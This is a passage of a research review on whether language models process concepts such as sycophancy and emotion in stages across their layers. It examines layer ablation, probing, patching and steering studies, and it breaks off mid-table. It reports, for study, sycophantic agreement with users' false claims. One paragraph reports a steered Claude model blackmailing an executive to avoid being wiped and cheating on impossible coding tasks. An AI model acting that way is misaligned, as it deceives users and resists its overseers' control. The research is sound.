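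So the BERT results meet the content condition, meet the order condition only on average, and do not test dependence. Later studies weakened even the claim about order. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined these probes along with an earlier set and concluded that the pipeline-like separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using their own probe, which also took account of token position, training round and random seed, they found stronger regularities than those associated with depth alone. They doubt that layer depth is the best way to explain how BERT works.

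Elazar and colleagues compared the pipeline with their erasure experiments, which test whether BERT actually uses a property. The results agreed for named entities, where late layers mattered most and erasing the information at layer 11 lowered word-prediction accuracy by 31 points. They disagreed for part of speech, which the pipeline puts first, because erasing it when the word was visible also did the most harm at layer 11.

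Probe results are also a weak guide to behaviour in newer models. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found no convincing evidence that how well probes recover syntax from a model predicts how well the model does on targeted tests of syntax. An orderly change in probe results across layers may therefore reveal little about the computation that produces the model's answers.

### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

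*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) applied Veit and colleagues' approach to language models. Lad and colleagues used four GPT-2 models, with 12 to 48 layers and up to 1.5 billion parameters, and four Pythia models, with 24 or 32 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. All are small and old by current standards. The test data were a million tokens from random passages of the Pile, a large text collection that Pythia was trained on and that includes text like GPT-2's training data.

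The experiments edited the model in two ways, without retraining it. A deletion skipped one whole layer, and a swap ran layer l + 1 before layer l, leaving everything else in place. The measures were how often the model's top prediction stayed the same after an edit, how far its next-token probabilities moved, and how uncertain its predictions became.

Lad and colleagues report that the edited models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and that models with more layers were more robust. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, was catastrophic and left the model highly uncertain about the next token rather than stuck on one wrong answer. Lad and colleagues think the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector, so without it the later layers receive a kind of input they never received in training. In Pythia, swapping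 the last layer with its neighbour was about as damaging as interfering with the first layer, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions after the same swap.

In the middle of the models, deleting a layer or swapping two layers did little damage, and swaps did less than deletions. After a swap, both layers still add to the residual stream, and only their order has changed. Lad and colleagues take the difference as evidence that some operations can run in either order, though they call for further experiments.

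This result is strong evidence against a new level of representation at every layer, but much weaker evidence against hierarchy in general, because swapping adjacent layers tests only whether those two layers depend on their order. Suppose layer 10 detects a user's opinion and layer 20 uses it. After any swap of adjacent layers, layer 10's output is still in the residual stream well before layer 20 uses it. A model could therefore tolerate every such swap and still contain this two-stage process.

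Robustness also seems to depend on training. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia partly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. GPT-2's layers also have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. Neither reason has to do with whether the model works in stages.

### Which of the four stages rest on ablation

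Lad and colleagues used these results and several other measurements to propose that language models process text in four stages. The table lists the two kinds of evidence separately.

| Proposed stage | What the model does | Evidence from deleting or swapping layers | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names | The first layer is essential | Early attention focuses on nearby tokens; some early heads assemble words that span several tokens |
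| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the text in context | None specific to this stage: the middle layers are robust | The logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction, while earlier studies found that probing and patching become more effective |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidate next tokens | Robustness fits the idea of many components voting | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about halfway; the logit lens starts to approach the final prediction |
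| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and adjusts confidence | The last layer is sensitive to swapping in Pythia, but much less so in GPT-2 | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them; MLP outputs are at their largest |

Deleting and swapping layers therefore distinguishes the two ends of a model from its middle, but does not separate feature engineering from prediction ensembling. The boundary between those two stages matters most for a claim about concepts, because it divides representing something from acting on it. The evidence for that boundary comes mainly from the logit lens and from counting neurons. The claim that Claude models have three regions of depth also rests largely on measurements other than deletion and swapping.

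Even for the first and last layers, ablation shows that a layer matters but not what it does. Deleting the first layer would ruin the model's output whether that layer assembled tokens into words (detokenization) or did something else that later layers rely on. The evidence for detokenization comes from studying attention. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, a head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier parts of a four-token word to its last token.

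The best evidence for voting also comes from outside the layer-removal experiments. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would be "-ing". Probes on several neurons did better than any probe on a single neuron, and probes on groups of token-promoting neurons sometimes beat the model's own average accuracy. This shows that the neurons carry complementary information, but only for one suffix, and it doesn't show that the whole second half of a model works the same way.

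Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, more than one stage can occur at once, and the results average over many tokens, so a particular kind of token may not follow the overall pattern. Of the three conditions for hierarchy, the four stages best satisfy the one about content, since the residual stream shifts from features of the text towards predictions of the next token. Testing whether the later stages use particular results from the earlier ones requires a different measurement.

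### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested dependence more directly. They skipped a layer s and then measured how much the contribution of each later layer l changed:

change(s, l) = ‖c_l − c̃_l‖ / ‖c_l‖,

where c_l is the layer's normal contribution and c̃_l is its contribution when layer s is missing. A value of 0 means that layer l did exactly what it would have done anyway. Most of the experiments used the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems from a benchmark called GSM8K. Csordás and colleagues chose maths because earlier studies had found that it suffers most when layers go missing.

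Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a much larger effect on what later layers contributed than skipping one in the second half, although the second-half layers mattered just as much for the output. They conclude that layers in the second half do important work largely independently of one another.

They then skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text, and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. If those layers were producing intermediate results that the model reused, skipping them should have affected later tokens more. Around the same depth, the logit lens's predictions begin to approach the model's final prediction, and layers switch from mostly erasing what is in the residual stream to mostly strengthening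 it. These results fit iterative refinement in the second half, but don't rule out hierarchy in the first.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more depth. If a model solves a problem in steps, later steps should happen in later layers, because each needs the result of the one before. They calculated the average depth of the layers that influence later tokens, on questions that require different numbers of reasoning steps and on maths problems of different difficulty. With 20 examples at each level, the average did not rise with difficulty. When they erased individual tokens in arithmetic problems, every token, including those needed only for the last step, mattered until about the middle of the model.

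This counts against the idea that the model breaks these problems down layer by layer, but the result may not hold for all transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, the models did use deeper layers for later steps.

They trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so they conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers instead of doing anything new. Tenney and colleagues had noticed a similar stretching between the two sizes of BERT, but they interpreted the order of tasks across the layers as a pipeline. Two models that both work in stages would also match in this way. The result therefore suggests that extra depth adds no new kind of computation, but it leaves open whether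 the shared computation is hierarchical.

The measure of change reflects how large a change in a layer's contribution is, not necessarily how much it matters for behaviour. Suppose a layer's contribution has length 10, and a component of length 1 carries the signal to agree with the user. If skipping an earlier layer removes only that component, the measured change is just 0.1, even though the behaviour may disappear. A low score therefore rules out heavy reliance on the earlier layer in general, but a small, specific signal could still pass between the two layers.

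### Skipping layers only while the prompt is read

A language model first processes the whole prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. Skipping a layer throughout damages both phases. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) added a test that skips a layer only while the model reads the prompt and restores it for the answer. Any effect on the answer must come from what the model stored while reading.

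Zhang and colleagues skipped layers in Qwen3-8B, again on GSM8K problems, either throughout or only during the prompt. In both cases, skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. They also subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and recomputed only that later layer. This tests direct dependence, because the layers in between cannot pass on the damage or compensate for it. Removing the contributions of middle layers had the largest effect here too. Csordás and colleagues had run a similar subtraction on Llama and found a few strongly linked pairs of layers, which were not always close together.

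Zhang and colleagues also examined what each layer contributes, using sequences that follow the same rules in two vocabularies with no words in common, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe to recognise the rules from each layer's contribution in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. It did best in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify. Those layers seem to add information about the abstract pattern as well as about particular words.

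This comes closer to showing hierarchy than the BERT probes did, because it includes evidence that content changes across layers and that later layers depend on middle ones. But the evidence of dependence comes from maths problems, while the evidence that middle layers write information about rules comes from word patterns. To connect the two, a study would have to change only the rule information in the middle layers and test whether later layers then follow the new rule.

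The location of this middle region also varies. The attention heads that combine information most strongly, by Zhang and colleagues' measure, lie in the early-to-middle layers of Qwen3-4B but cover a broader range in Qwen3-14B. Zhang and colleagues say what matters is that these heads are concentrated somewhere away from the first and last layers. This is a reasonable general description, but it makes the claim easier to satisfy. They also note that their experiments cover mainly maths and symbolic reasoning, and do not identify the algorithm the layers carry out.

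The prompt-only version could be useful for studying sycophancy, where the user's opinion is in the prompt and the agreement is in the reply. If skipping a layer during the prompt reduced agreement, damage to the model's ability to write could not explain the reduction, at least after the first token of the reply. But the model might still have misread the question. The method also separates reading from writing in time, and both use every layer, so a difference between them is not by itself evidence that processing happens in stages from early to late layers.

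### Depth regimes as coarse summaries

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, switched off attention or the MLPs from a chosen depth to the end, rather than removing one layer. They did this in the 24-layer Pythia-410M and present results for two short prompts.

Switching off the MLPs was much more harmful than switching off attention. Switching off MLPs starting in the early layers could lower the model's original top prediction by several orders of magnitude in the ranking of possible next tokens. Another test switched off attention at every token except the last and measured how the predictions at individual words in a prompt changed. Starting at a later layer generally changed these predictions less, but the pattern differed between "recognition" and "symbolic", two words in the same sentence. A single boundary for the whole model would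 therefore hide differences between tokens.

Some of the decline is inevitable, because an intervention that starts later removes attention from fewer layers. Starting at layer 5 removes it from 19 layers and starting at layer 20 removes it from 4, while starting after the last layer would change nothing. As with activation patching, only the shape of the curve can be informative, and here it was not strictly monotonic.

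Nishikawa and colleagues suggest that the model first explores possible outputs, then selects one, then refines it. They offer this as an interpretive summary of the results, "rather than a directly identified set of layer boundaries". They also warn that switching off a component may push the model into states it rarely enters in normal use. If the output survives, the model can produce it without that component under that intervention, but this does not show that the component normally does nothing.

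Their caution applies well beyond one small model. In Lad and colleagues' work, too, several quantities change at roughly similar depths, but different tokens and measurements need not share a boundary. Knowing that a model's second half looks more like refinement than its first half does is useful, but it is not enough to assign a function to layer 12 or layer 20.

### Why text prediction does not settle the matter for behaviour

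Most tokens in ordinary text have nothing to do with sycophancy or emotion. If one token in 200 depended on whether the model agrees with a user, deleting a layer could reverse all of these choices and lower the overall rate of unchanged predictions by only half a percentage point. Lad and colleagues' deletions and swaps changed far more predictions than that, so "robust" middle layers could still be essential to a particular behaviour. Many of the models in these experiments, including GPT-2 and Pythia, were also trained only to continue text, and may lack the mechanisms that produce sycophancy in a chatbot.

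The opposite error is just as easy to make, since a drop in sycophancy may only reflect general damage to the model. Researchers would need to check that the model still understands the user's opinion and can answer similar questions when no opinion is present. Models with missing layers still do well on many benchmarks, but much less well on maths problems that require several steps. There is therefore no reason to assume that removing layers will affect a behavioural concept the way it affects general text on average.

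A model can also combine several kinds of processing. It might refine its next-token prediction over dozens of layers while a few components detect an opinion and pass that information to a few others. Deleting layers and averaging the effects over a million tokens would mostly reveal the refinement. Similarly, a model whose overall processing is clearly hierarchical might handle one behaviour through many redundant parallel signals.

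In Lad and colleagues' account, a model builds features in its first half and begins turning them into predictions about halfway through, whatever the text's subject. Chen and colleagues found depths in Llama-3.1-8B of about layer 12 of 32 for the user's opinion and layer 17 for the answer. These depths would be expected if the model handled opinions like any other information in a prompt, so the timing alone cannot show that sycophancy has stages of its own.

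## Layer-by-layer interventions on sycophancy, emotion and other behavioural concepts

Experiments on a specific behaviour can test hierarchy more directly than experiments on general text, because the researcher knows which information should matter. If a model agrees with a user's wrong opinion, the researcher can look for a representation of that opinion inside the model, change it, and see whether the answer changes. Most studies do only part of this. They may read a concept at every layer but intervene at only one, or measure one signal and change another.

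### When sycophantic agreement becomes distinguishable

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour at every layer, using simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements. They scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it (0.5 is chance).

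In Qwen3-30B, sycophantic and genuine agreement were poorly separated at layers 5 to 15, where the AUROC was about 0.6 to 0.8. At layers 20 to 30, the AUROC was above 0.97. The early layers mostly separated agreement from disagreement, and a signal that did only this would produce a score in the same range. For example, if half of the comparison examples were disagreements, ranked correctly every time, and half were genuine agreements, ranked at random, the AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

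The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement show the same pattern. Their cosine similarity was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, fell to 0.07 by layer 25, and partly rose again from layer 30. Vennemeyer and colleagues found similar geometry in four other models, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters.

This is evidence about order, since a general agreement signal appears before a more specific one. But it is correlational, and the specific signal may not be about sycophancy. The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the repeated claim is true, so the separation at layer 20 could mark the point where the model represents "18 − 12 = 5" as false. Praise became separable much earlier, by layer 8, but the researchers had written the praise into the responses that the model read. This may show how early a model detects flattering words, rather than when it computes whether its own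 response will flatter.

Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the directions for one behaviour and tested whether they could still detect the others. In the first ten layers, removing genuine agreement made sycophantic agreement harder to detect. In later layers, each behaviour became undetectable only when they removed its own directions. They removed the directions and scored the result at the same layer, so the test describes the geometry of that layer. To test whether the later distinction depends on the earlier agreement signal, one would remove that signal at layer 8, for example, run the remaining layers, and see whether the two kinds of agreement still separated at layer 25.

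### What the steering tests add

The steering experiments provide causal evidence. On average across all layers of Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other behaviours by at most 1.0. Subtracting the genuine-agreement direction changed genuine agreement by 8.7 points and the others by at most 0.4.

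The starting rates make these results hard to interpret, because a single direction that made the model agree with anything could produce the same selectivity that looks like two independent mechanisms. Without steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Adding the shared direction would therefore raise sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement at its maximum. Subtracting it would lower genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near zero.

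Harder tests help to rule this out. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs before steering, so the rate had room to rise or fall. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed its target behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, and for the genuine direction the ratio was 2.9. In conversations where a user kept pressing a false assumption, steering along the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, against 0.02 for the genuine direction. The two directions differed much less in how many extra times they made the model reverse its position (0.14 against 0.10).

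The two directions have partly different effects, which supports the claim that sycophancy is more than one thing but provides little evidence about stages of processing. Vennemeyer and colleagues ran both of the harder tests at layer 46, near the end of the model and far from the layers where the directions split. Steering was also selective across a wide range of layers. In Qwen3-30B, it met their standard for sycophantic agreement at 54% of layers. The standard required the target to change by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as anything else.

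### Two stages or one growing signal

Wang and colleagues also infer stages from a difference in depth. Their first stage, the shift at around layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, rests on a "decision score" that uses the logit lens to compare the four possible answers:

DS(x) = (l_x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit),

where l_x is the logit of answer x. For the second stage, they measured how far apart the model's full next-token predictions were with and without the opinion. This divergence stayed close to zero until later, and they put its peak at about layer 23 in one place and at layer 32 in another.

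A single signal that grows with depth could produce both results. Suppose the logits at layer 19 are 0.1 for the correct answer, 0.2 for the user's answer and 0 for the other two. If all four are multiplied by ten a few layers later, the decision score stays the same because it divides by the range, but the probabilities change a lot, so the divergence can grow. The gap between the two curves may therefore come from the different scales of the two measures rather than from two steps in the computation.

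Wang and colleagues then tested for causation with activation patching. Patching the state from the run without an opinion into the run with one reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. But they patched at layer 32, the model's last, where a patch is almost certain to change the answer. The result therefore doesn't show where the opinion had its effect or whether the proposed second stage depends on the first.

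Their null result about user expertise has a similar limitation. Telling the model that the user was a beginner or an expert changed sycophancy by at most 4.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that models do not encode expertise because activations for the three levels of expertise largely overlapped at layer 32. But the model could have represented expertise in its middle layers without using it for the answer.

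### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Chen and colleagues have the best evidence for separate stages. They found that the opinion takes effect about five layers before Llama-3.1-8B retrieves an answer at layer 17. They then patched individual attention heads at the last token with values from the run without an opinion.

This revealed two groups:

- Before layer 17, a few heads mattered when the user had stated an opinion, but mattered little when the experimenters had only swapped the answer labels. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads.
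- From layer 17 on, heads mattered in both cases, and a head's effect in one strongly predicted its effect in the other (correlation 0.85, against 0.26 for the early heads). These are the answer retrieval heads.

Patching the four strongest opinion heads, out of 1,024 heads in the model, cut sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. The starting rate is 100% because Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the opinion changed the answer. The signal was more spread out in the other two models, where patching ten heads lowered the rate to 18.6% (Mistral-7B) and 23.0% (Gemma-2-9B).

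Ablating whole heads gave a compatible result. Setting a single opinion head in Llama to zero raised accuracy by up to 44% when a wrong opinion was given and lowered it by at most 6% when no opinion was given, a pattern that general damage to the model would not explain.

The two groups also carried different information. Probes on the opinion heads could read the user's answer but not the correct one, while probes on the retrieval heads could read whichever answer the model was about to give. Chen and colleagues copied head outputs between unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion, to find out what form the opinion took. Copying a retrieval head's output made the wrong answer from the first question much more likely on the second. Copying an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect. They conclude that the opinion heads mainly carry a reference, something like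 "the option the user named", which later layers have to look up in the prompt.

Changing the wording tested whether the heads respond to the user's opinion or just copy a letter. Three changes were tried: removing the answer letters from the questions, having the user propose the wrong answer in a second turn, and having the user describe an answer without using any of its words. In each case, eight of the ten strongest early heads stayed the same.

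This meets the order condition with an intervention and a good control, and it largely meets the content condition, since a reference to an option is a different kind of information from an answer. The evidence for dependence is less direct. Patching the opinion heads changes the final answer, and the retrieval heads carry the wrong answer when an opinion is present. These results suggest that the opinion heads redirect the retrieval heads, but the opinion heads could also affect the output by another route. Patching the opinion heads and checking whether the retrieval heads return to the correct answer would test this.

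The process may not be specific to sycophancy either. Chen and colleagues found much the same heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training as an assistant, using prompts that stated the wrong answer as a bare fact and included no user. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base and instruction-tuned models. The strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect in the instruction-tuned model as in the base model, while the late heads had almost exactly the same effect in both. Assistant training seems to have amplified an existing way of using answers mentioned in the prompt.

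### Whether a few heads make a stage

If intervening at one site in a model changes a behaviour, the behaviour can be influenced there. The site is a processing stage only if it also computes something that later components use. Other studies of sycophancy have found influential attention heads, but the evidence that these heads are stages is weaker than the evidence that they influence sycophancy.

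*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* studied cases where a model answers correctly and the user replies that the answer seems wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate at separating dialogues in which the model gave in from those in which it held firm. However, the dialogues included the model's second answer, so the probe may partly have detected an apology in the text.

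The paper then compared steering at different components. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the user's challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction, MLPs | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
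| Probe direction, MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

In Llama, steering the residual stream along the probe's direction worked about as well as steering it along random directions, which served as a control. Only steering at the heads clearly beat its control. That comparison is uneven, because the researchers searched over the number of heads and the strength of the intervention, and steering several heads is not equivalent to steering one layer. The benefit was also smaller on other benchmarks. On one set of science questions, Gemma's rate fell only from 52.4% to 51.5%.

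The effective heads lie mostly in the middle layers and attend strongly to the user's expression of doubt, which suggests how the pressure might reach the answer. The experiments do not establish what happens before or after these heads. The heads may also differ from Chen and colleagues' opinion heads. When they replaced the stated opinion with a bare "Are you sure?", only four of the ten strongest early heads stayed the same. Several of the new ones carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. A sequence of stages found for one form of sycophancy may therefore not apply to another.

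By contrast, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found heads that made a model more sycophantic when zeroed. Pandey ranked the heads in twelve models by how much their output differed between right and wrong user opinions, then by how much it differed between true and false statements with no user involved. Many heads ranked near the top both times, including 13 of the top 15 in Gemma-2-2B. Zeroing the shared heads in that model raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

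Removing the heads that Chen and colleagues identified makes a model less sycophantic, while removing the ones Pandey identified makes it more so. Both results make sense if the two studies isolated different signals. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which picks out heads that carry the opinion. Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones, which picks out heads that respond when the opinion is wrong. Removing those heads weakens a signal that helps keep the model from agreeing.

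Pandey concludes that the models detect the user's error and agree anyway. The accuracy result complicates this conclusion, because removing the shared heads did not hurt the model's judgement of facts. Other components must be able to support that judgement, so the heads may pass on information that is also computed in other parts of the model.

Pandey also used path patching, which changes only the signal travelling along one connection between components. This method traces influence from one component to another, so it comes closer to testing dependence than a layer profile does. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections correlated at 0.993 between sycophancy and judging facts. This shows that the two tasks use the same connections, but not that those connections lead from detecting an error to choosing a response.

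A comparison of two releases of Llama 70B offers indirect evidence for such a division. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 share a base model, and sycophancy fell from 39% in the older version to 3.5% in the newer, yet most of the shared heads remained. Removing the direction that distinguishes wrong opinions from right ones raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in the older version and 27 in the newer. The newer version had more room to rise, but its increase was also larger as a share of that room (28% against 17%). Pandey interprets this as evidence that the new training weakened the path to agreement and left error detection intact. At this size, though, ablating the shared heads no longer had a clear effect, which Pandey attributes to redundancy.

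Results differ again when the user's view is a matter of opinion. Pandey found that agreement on contested questions involves some of the same heads, but that they write in a direction nearly orthogonal to the one for factual errors. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that factual and opinion sycophancy have a more unified representation in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct ones in Llama-3.1-8B.

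### Emotion concepts across the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an emotional concept across layers. The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025 and which is much larger than the open models above. The model wrote short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated features. They call the resulting concept directions emotion vectors.

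They then compared prompts that differed in a single detail:

- **Dose.** A user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. At the digit that differs, early layers showed no systematic difference in emotion. In later layers the "terrified" vector became more active for the dangerous dose, most of all just before the model's reply.
- **Negation.** At the emotion word itself, early layers responded alike to a user who was feeling an emotion and one who was not. By the late layers, the response to the negated version had dropped to near zero.
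- **Context.** A user says that a marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes the same anniversary party. Early layers differed mainly at the word "good" or "hard". Late layers still differed during the description of the party.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers represent the emotional meaning of individual words, while later layers combine it with context and represent the emotion relevant to what the model will write next. This fits the order and content conditions, but one would also expect it of transformers in general, because a token's own meaning is available before the first layer runs and its context can arrive only through attention. The same progression should appear for a concept with no emotional content, such as which meaning of "bank" applies in a sentence.

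Position in the text matters as well as depth. A few words after the negation, at the end of the user's statement, early layers already represented the two versions differently. In another experiment, emotion vectors just before the reply predicted the emotions in the reply better (correlation 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (0.59). This suggests that the model prepares an emotional tone before it starts writing. But the experiment compared two positions in the text, so it does not show a sequence of processing across layers.

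### What steering emotions changes

All of the layer comparisons above come from reading activations under different prompts. They show that the prompt affects each layer, but not that the late layers compute their result from the emotion represented in the early ones.

The causal evidence comes from steering. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and these choices gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. The researchers then added emotion vectors while the model read about some of the activities, and left the others unsteered as controls. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, vectors that better predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them more (correlation 0.85).

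Steering also changed more serious behaviour. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being wiped, it did so in 72% of runs when a little of the "desperate" vector was added, and in none when the same amount was subtracted. On programming tasks with no legitimate solution, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to 70% with strong steering towards it. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting it made the model less sycophantic but harsher. These vectors may therefore affect sycophancy by changing how warm replies are in general.

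The steering results are strong evidence that emotion vectors influence behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the model processes emotion in stages. In an appendix, Sofroniew and colleagues compare how interventions at different layers affect preferences, and describe the middle layers as the causally relevant ones. However, the layers where an added vector works best can differ from those where the model normally does the computation. They report the blackmail, cheating and sycophancy results by emotion and steering strength, not by layer. One could test whether the later stage depends on the earlier one by removing the early response to a word such as "hard" and checking whether the later, contextual emotion representation disappears.

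### Three proposed stages of reflection

Researchers have linked other behaviours, including refusal, to directions in the residual stream. Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) went further in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, which studied what happens when a reasoning model interrupts itself with a word such as "Wait" and reconsiders. Using 200 school-level maths problems and two small reasoning models, they proposed three stages, intervened at an early one and measured the effect at later ones.

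| Proposed stage | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking (36 layers) | What the logit lens reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent control | Layers 8–15 | Layers 11–22 | "Detailed" or "concise", from the difference between prompts that ask for each |
| Semantic pivot | Layers 16–21 | Layers 23–27 | Turning words such as "but", and concluding words such as "so" |
| Overt behaviour | Layers 22–27 | Layers 28–35 | Reflection words such as "Wait" |

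They steered the models in the first stage, along the direction that separates prompts asking for detailed reasoning from those asking for concise reasoning. Steering towards detail made turning words more likely relative to concluding words in the second stage, and made reflection words more likely in the third. Steering towards concision had the opposite effects, and stronger steering had larger effects. The pattern held on medical questions and for the word "Hmm". Steering other groups of layers, as a control, had less effect on how long the models reasoned.

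This shows that a change in the early layers affects both later readings, which is causal evidence that the later layers depend on the earlier ones. The evidence that the third stage depends on the second is weaker. An edit at layer 10 can influence every layer after it, so the first stage could affect the turning words and the signal for "Wait" separately. Du and colleagues call the result a causal chain, but to establish one, they would have to steer the first stage while keeping the second at its normal values, and find that the effect on "Wait" disappeared.

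The choice of words also helps create the appearance of separate stages. Du and colleagues took the reflection words from the most likely tokens at the final layer, just before the model wrote "Wait", so these words were bound to become prominent towards the end. They took the turning words from the tokens that stood out at the most striking middle layer. The two lists share "Wait", "But" and "Let". Du and colleagues track these shared words separately and find that they account for much of the turning words' late activity. The rise of concluding words in the middle layers and their later decline are better evidence of a change in content, because that list does not overlap with the reflection words.

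### Jealousy and its components

*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) starts from a hierarchical psychological theory, in which jealousy of a more successful person depends on two judgements: that the other person did better, and that the area of their success matters to one's own sense of self. A model that worked the same way would represent these two judgements first and then use them to represent jealousy.

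They studied eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For jealousy and each of the two judgements, they fitted a difference-of-means direction to 200 pairs of short scenarios that differed only in that factor. They then removed the overlap between the directions, used regression to estimate how much each judgement contributes to jealousy, and steered along the directions to change the models' answers. As a placebo, they built a fourth direction from whether the events took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday, which should have no bearing on jealousy. This control is useful because almost any consistent difference between two sets of texts will yield a direction.

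Shou and Guan report that jealousy is a linear combination of the two judgements, that steering along them changes how jealous the models judge a character to be, and that the representations become stable in the middle to late layers. The steering result makes the first finding more than a correlation. But a linear combination can exist within a single layer, and it would also appear if the model computed jealousy and the two judgements separately from the same words. The theory more specifically predicts that erasing the judgement that the other person did better, in the layers before jealousy appears, should prevent jealousy from forming in later layers, while erasing an unrelated concept such as the day of the week should not.

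## Verbalizable concepts and the claim of three regions of depth

The jealousy study did not run the most useful test, which is to change an intermediate result partway through a model and check whether the final result changes to match. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, includes several such tests on Claude models. The paper also claims, more broadly, that early layers form a "sensory" region, middle layers a "workspace", and the last few layers a "motor" region that produces the next token.

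The names come from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which specialised brain systems work in parallel and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many of them can read. We can ask whether the three regions exist without settling the question of consciousness. The evidence that some computations run in dependent steps is considerably stronger than the evidence for the regions.

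### The J-lens and the J-space

The logit lens ignores the remaining layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what they do on average. A tiny change to the stream at layer l and token t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final stream at that token and later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this shift. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts:

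J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t), over prompts and over tokens t and t′ ≥ t.

They then score every token in the vocabulary with

lens(h_l) = softmax(W · norm(J_l h_l)),

where W is the unembedding matrix. If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Each row of W·J_l is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The averaging matters because a "spider" direction might lead to "8" on a question about legs, but across many prompts its consistent effect should be to make "spider" more likely.

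The vocabulary contains more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so unrestricted combinations of J-lens vectors could produce almost any activation. The J-space therefore includes only activations built from a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in that set. These components account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. Each vector stands for a single token, so the method works poorly for some behavioural concepts, such as "blackmail", which appears only as the fragment "black".

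Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100. Layer 38 is therefore 38% of the way through the model, and neighbouring samples are about four points apart.

### The evidence for three regions

The proposed boundaries, at about layers 38 and 92, come from several measurements that change at similar depths.

| Measurement | Before layer 38 | Layers 38 to 92 | After layer 92 |
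|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of J-lens vectors' geometry between layers | One block of similar layers | A second, long block | A third, small block |
| How often the lens's top words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Steep rise |
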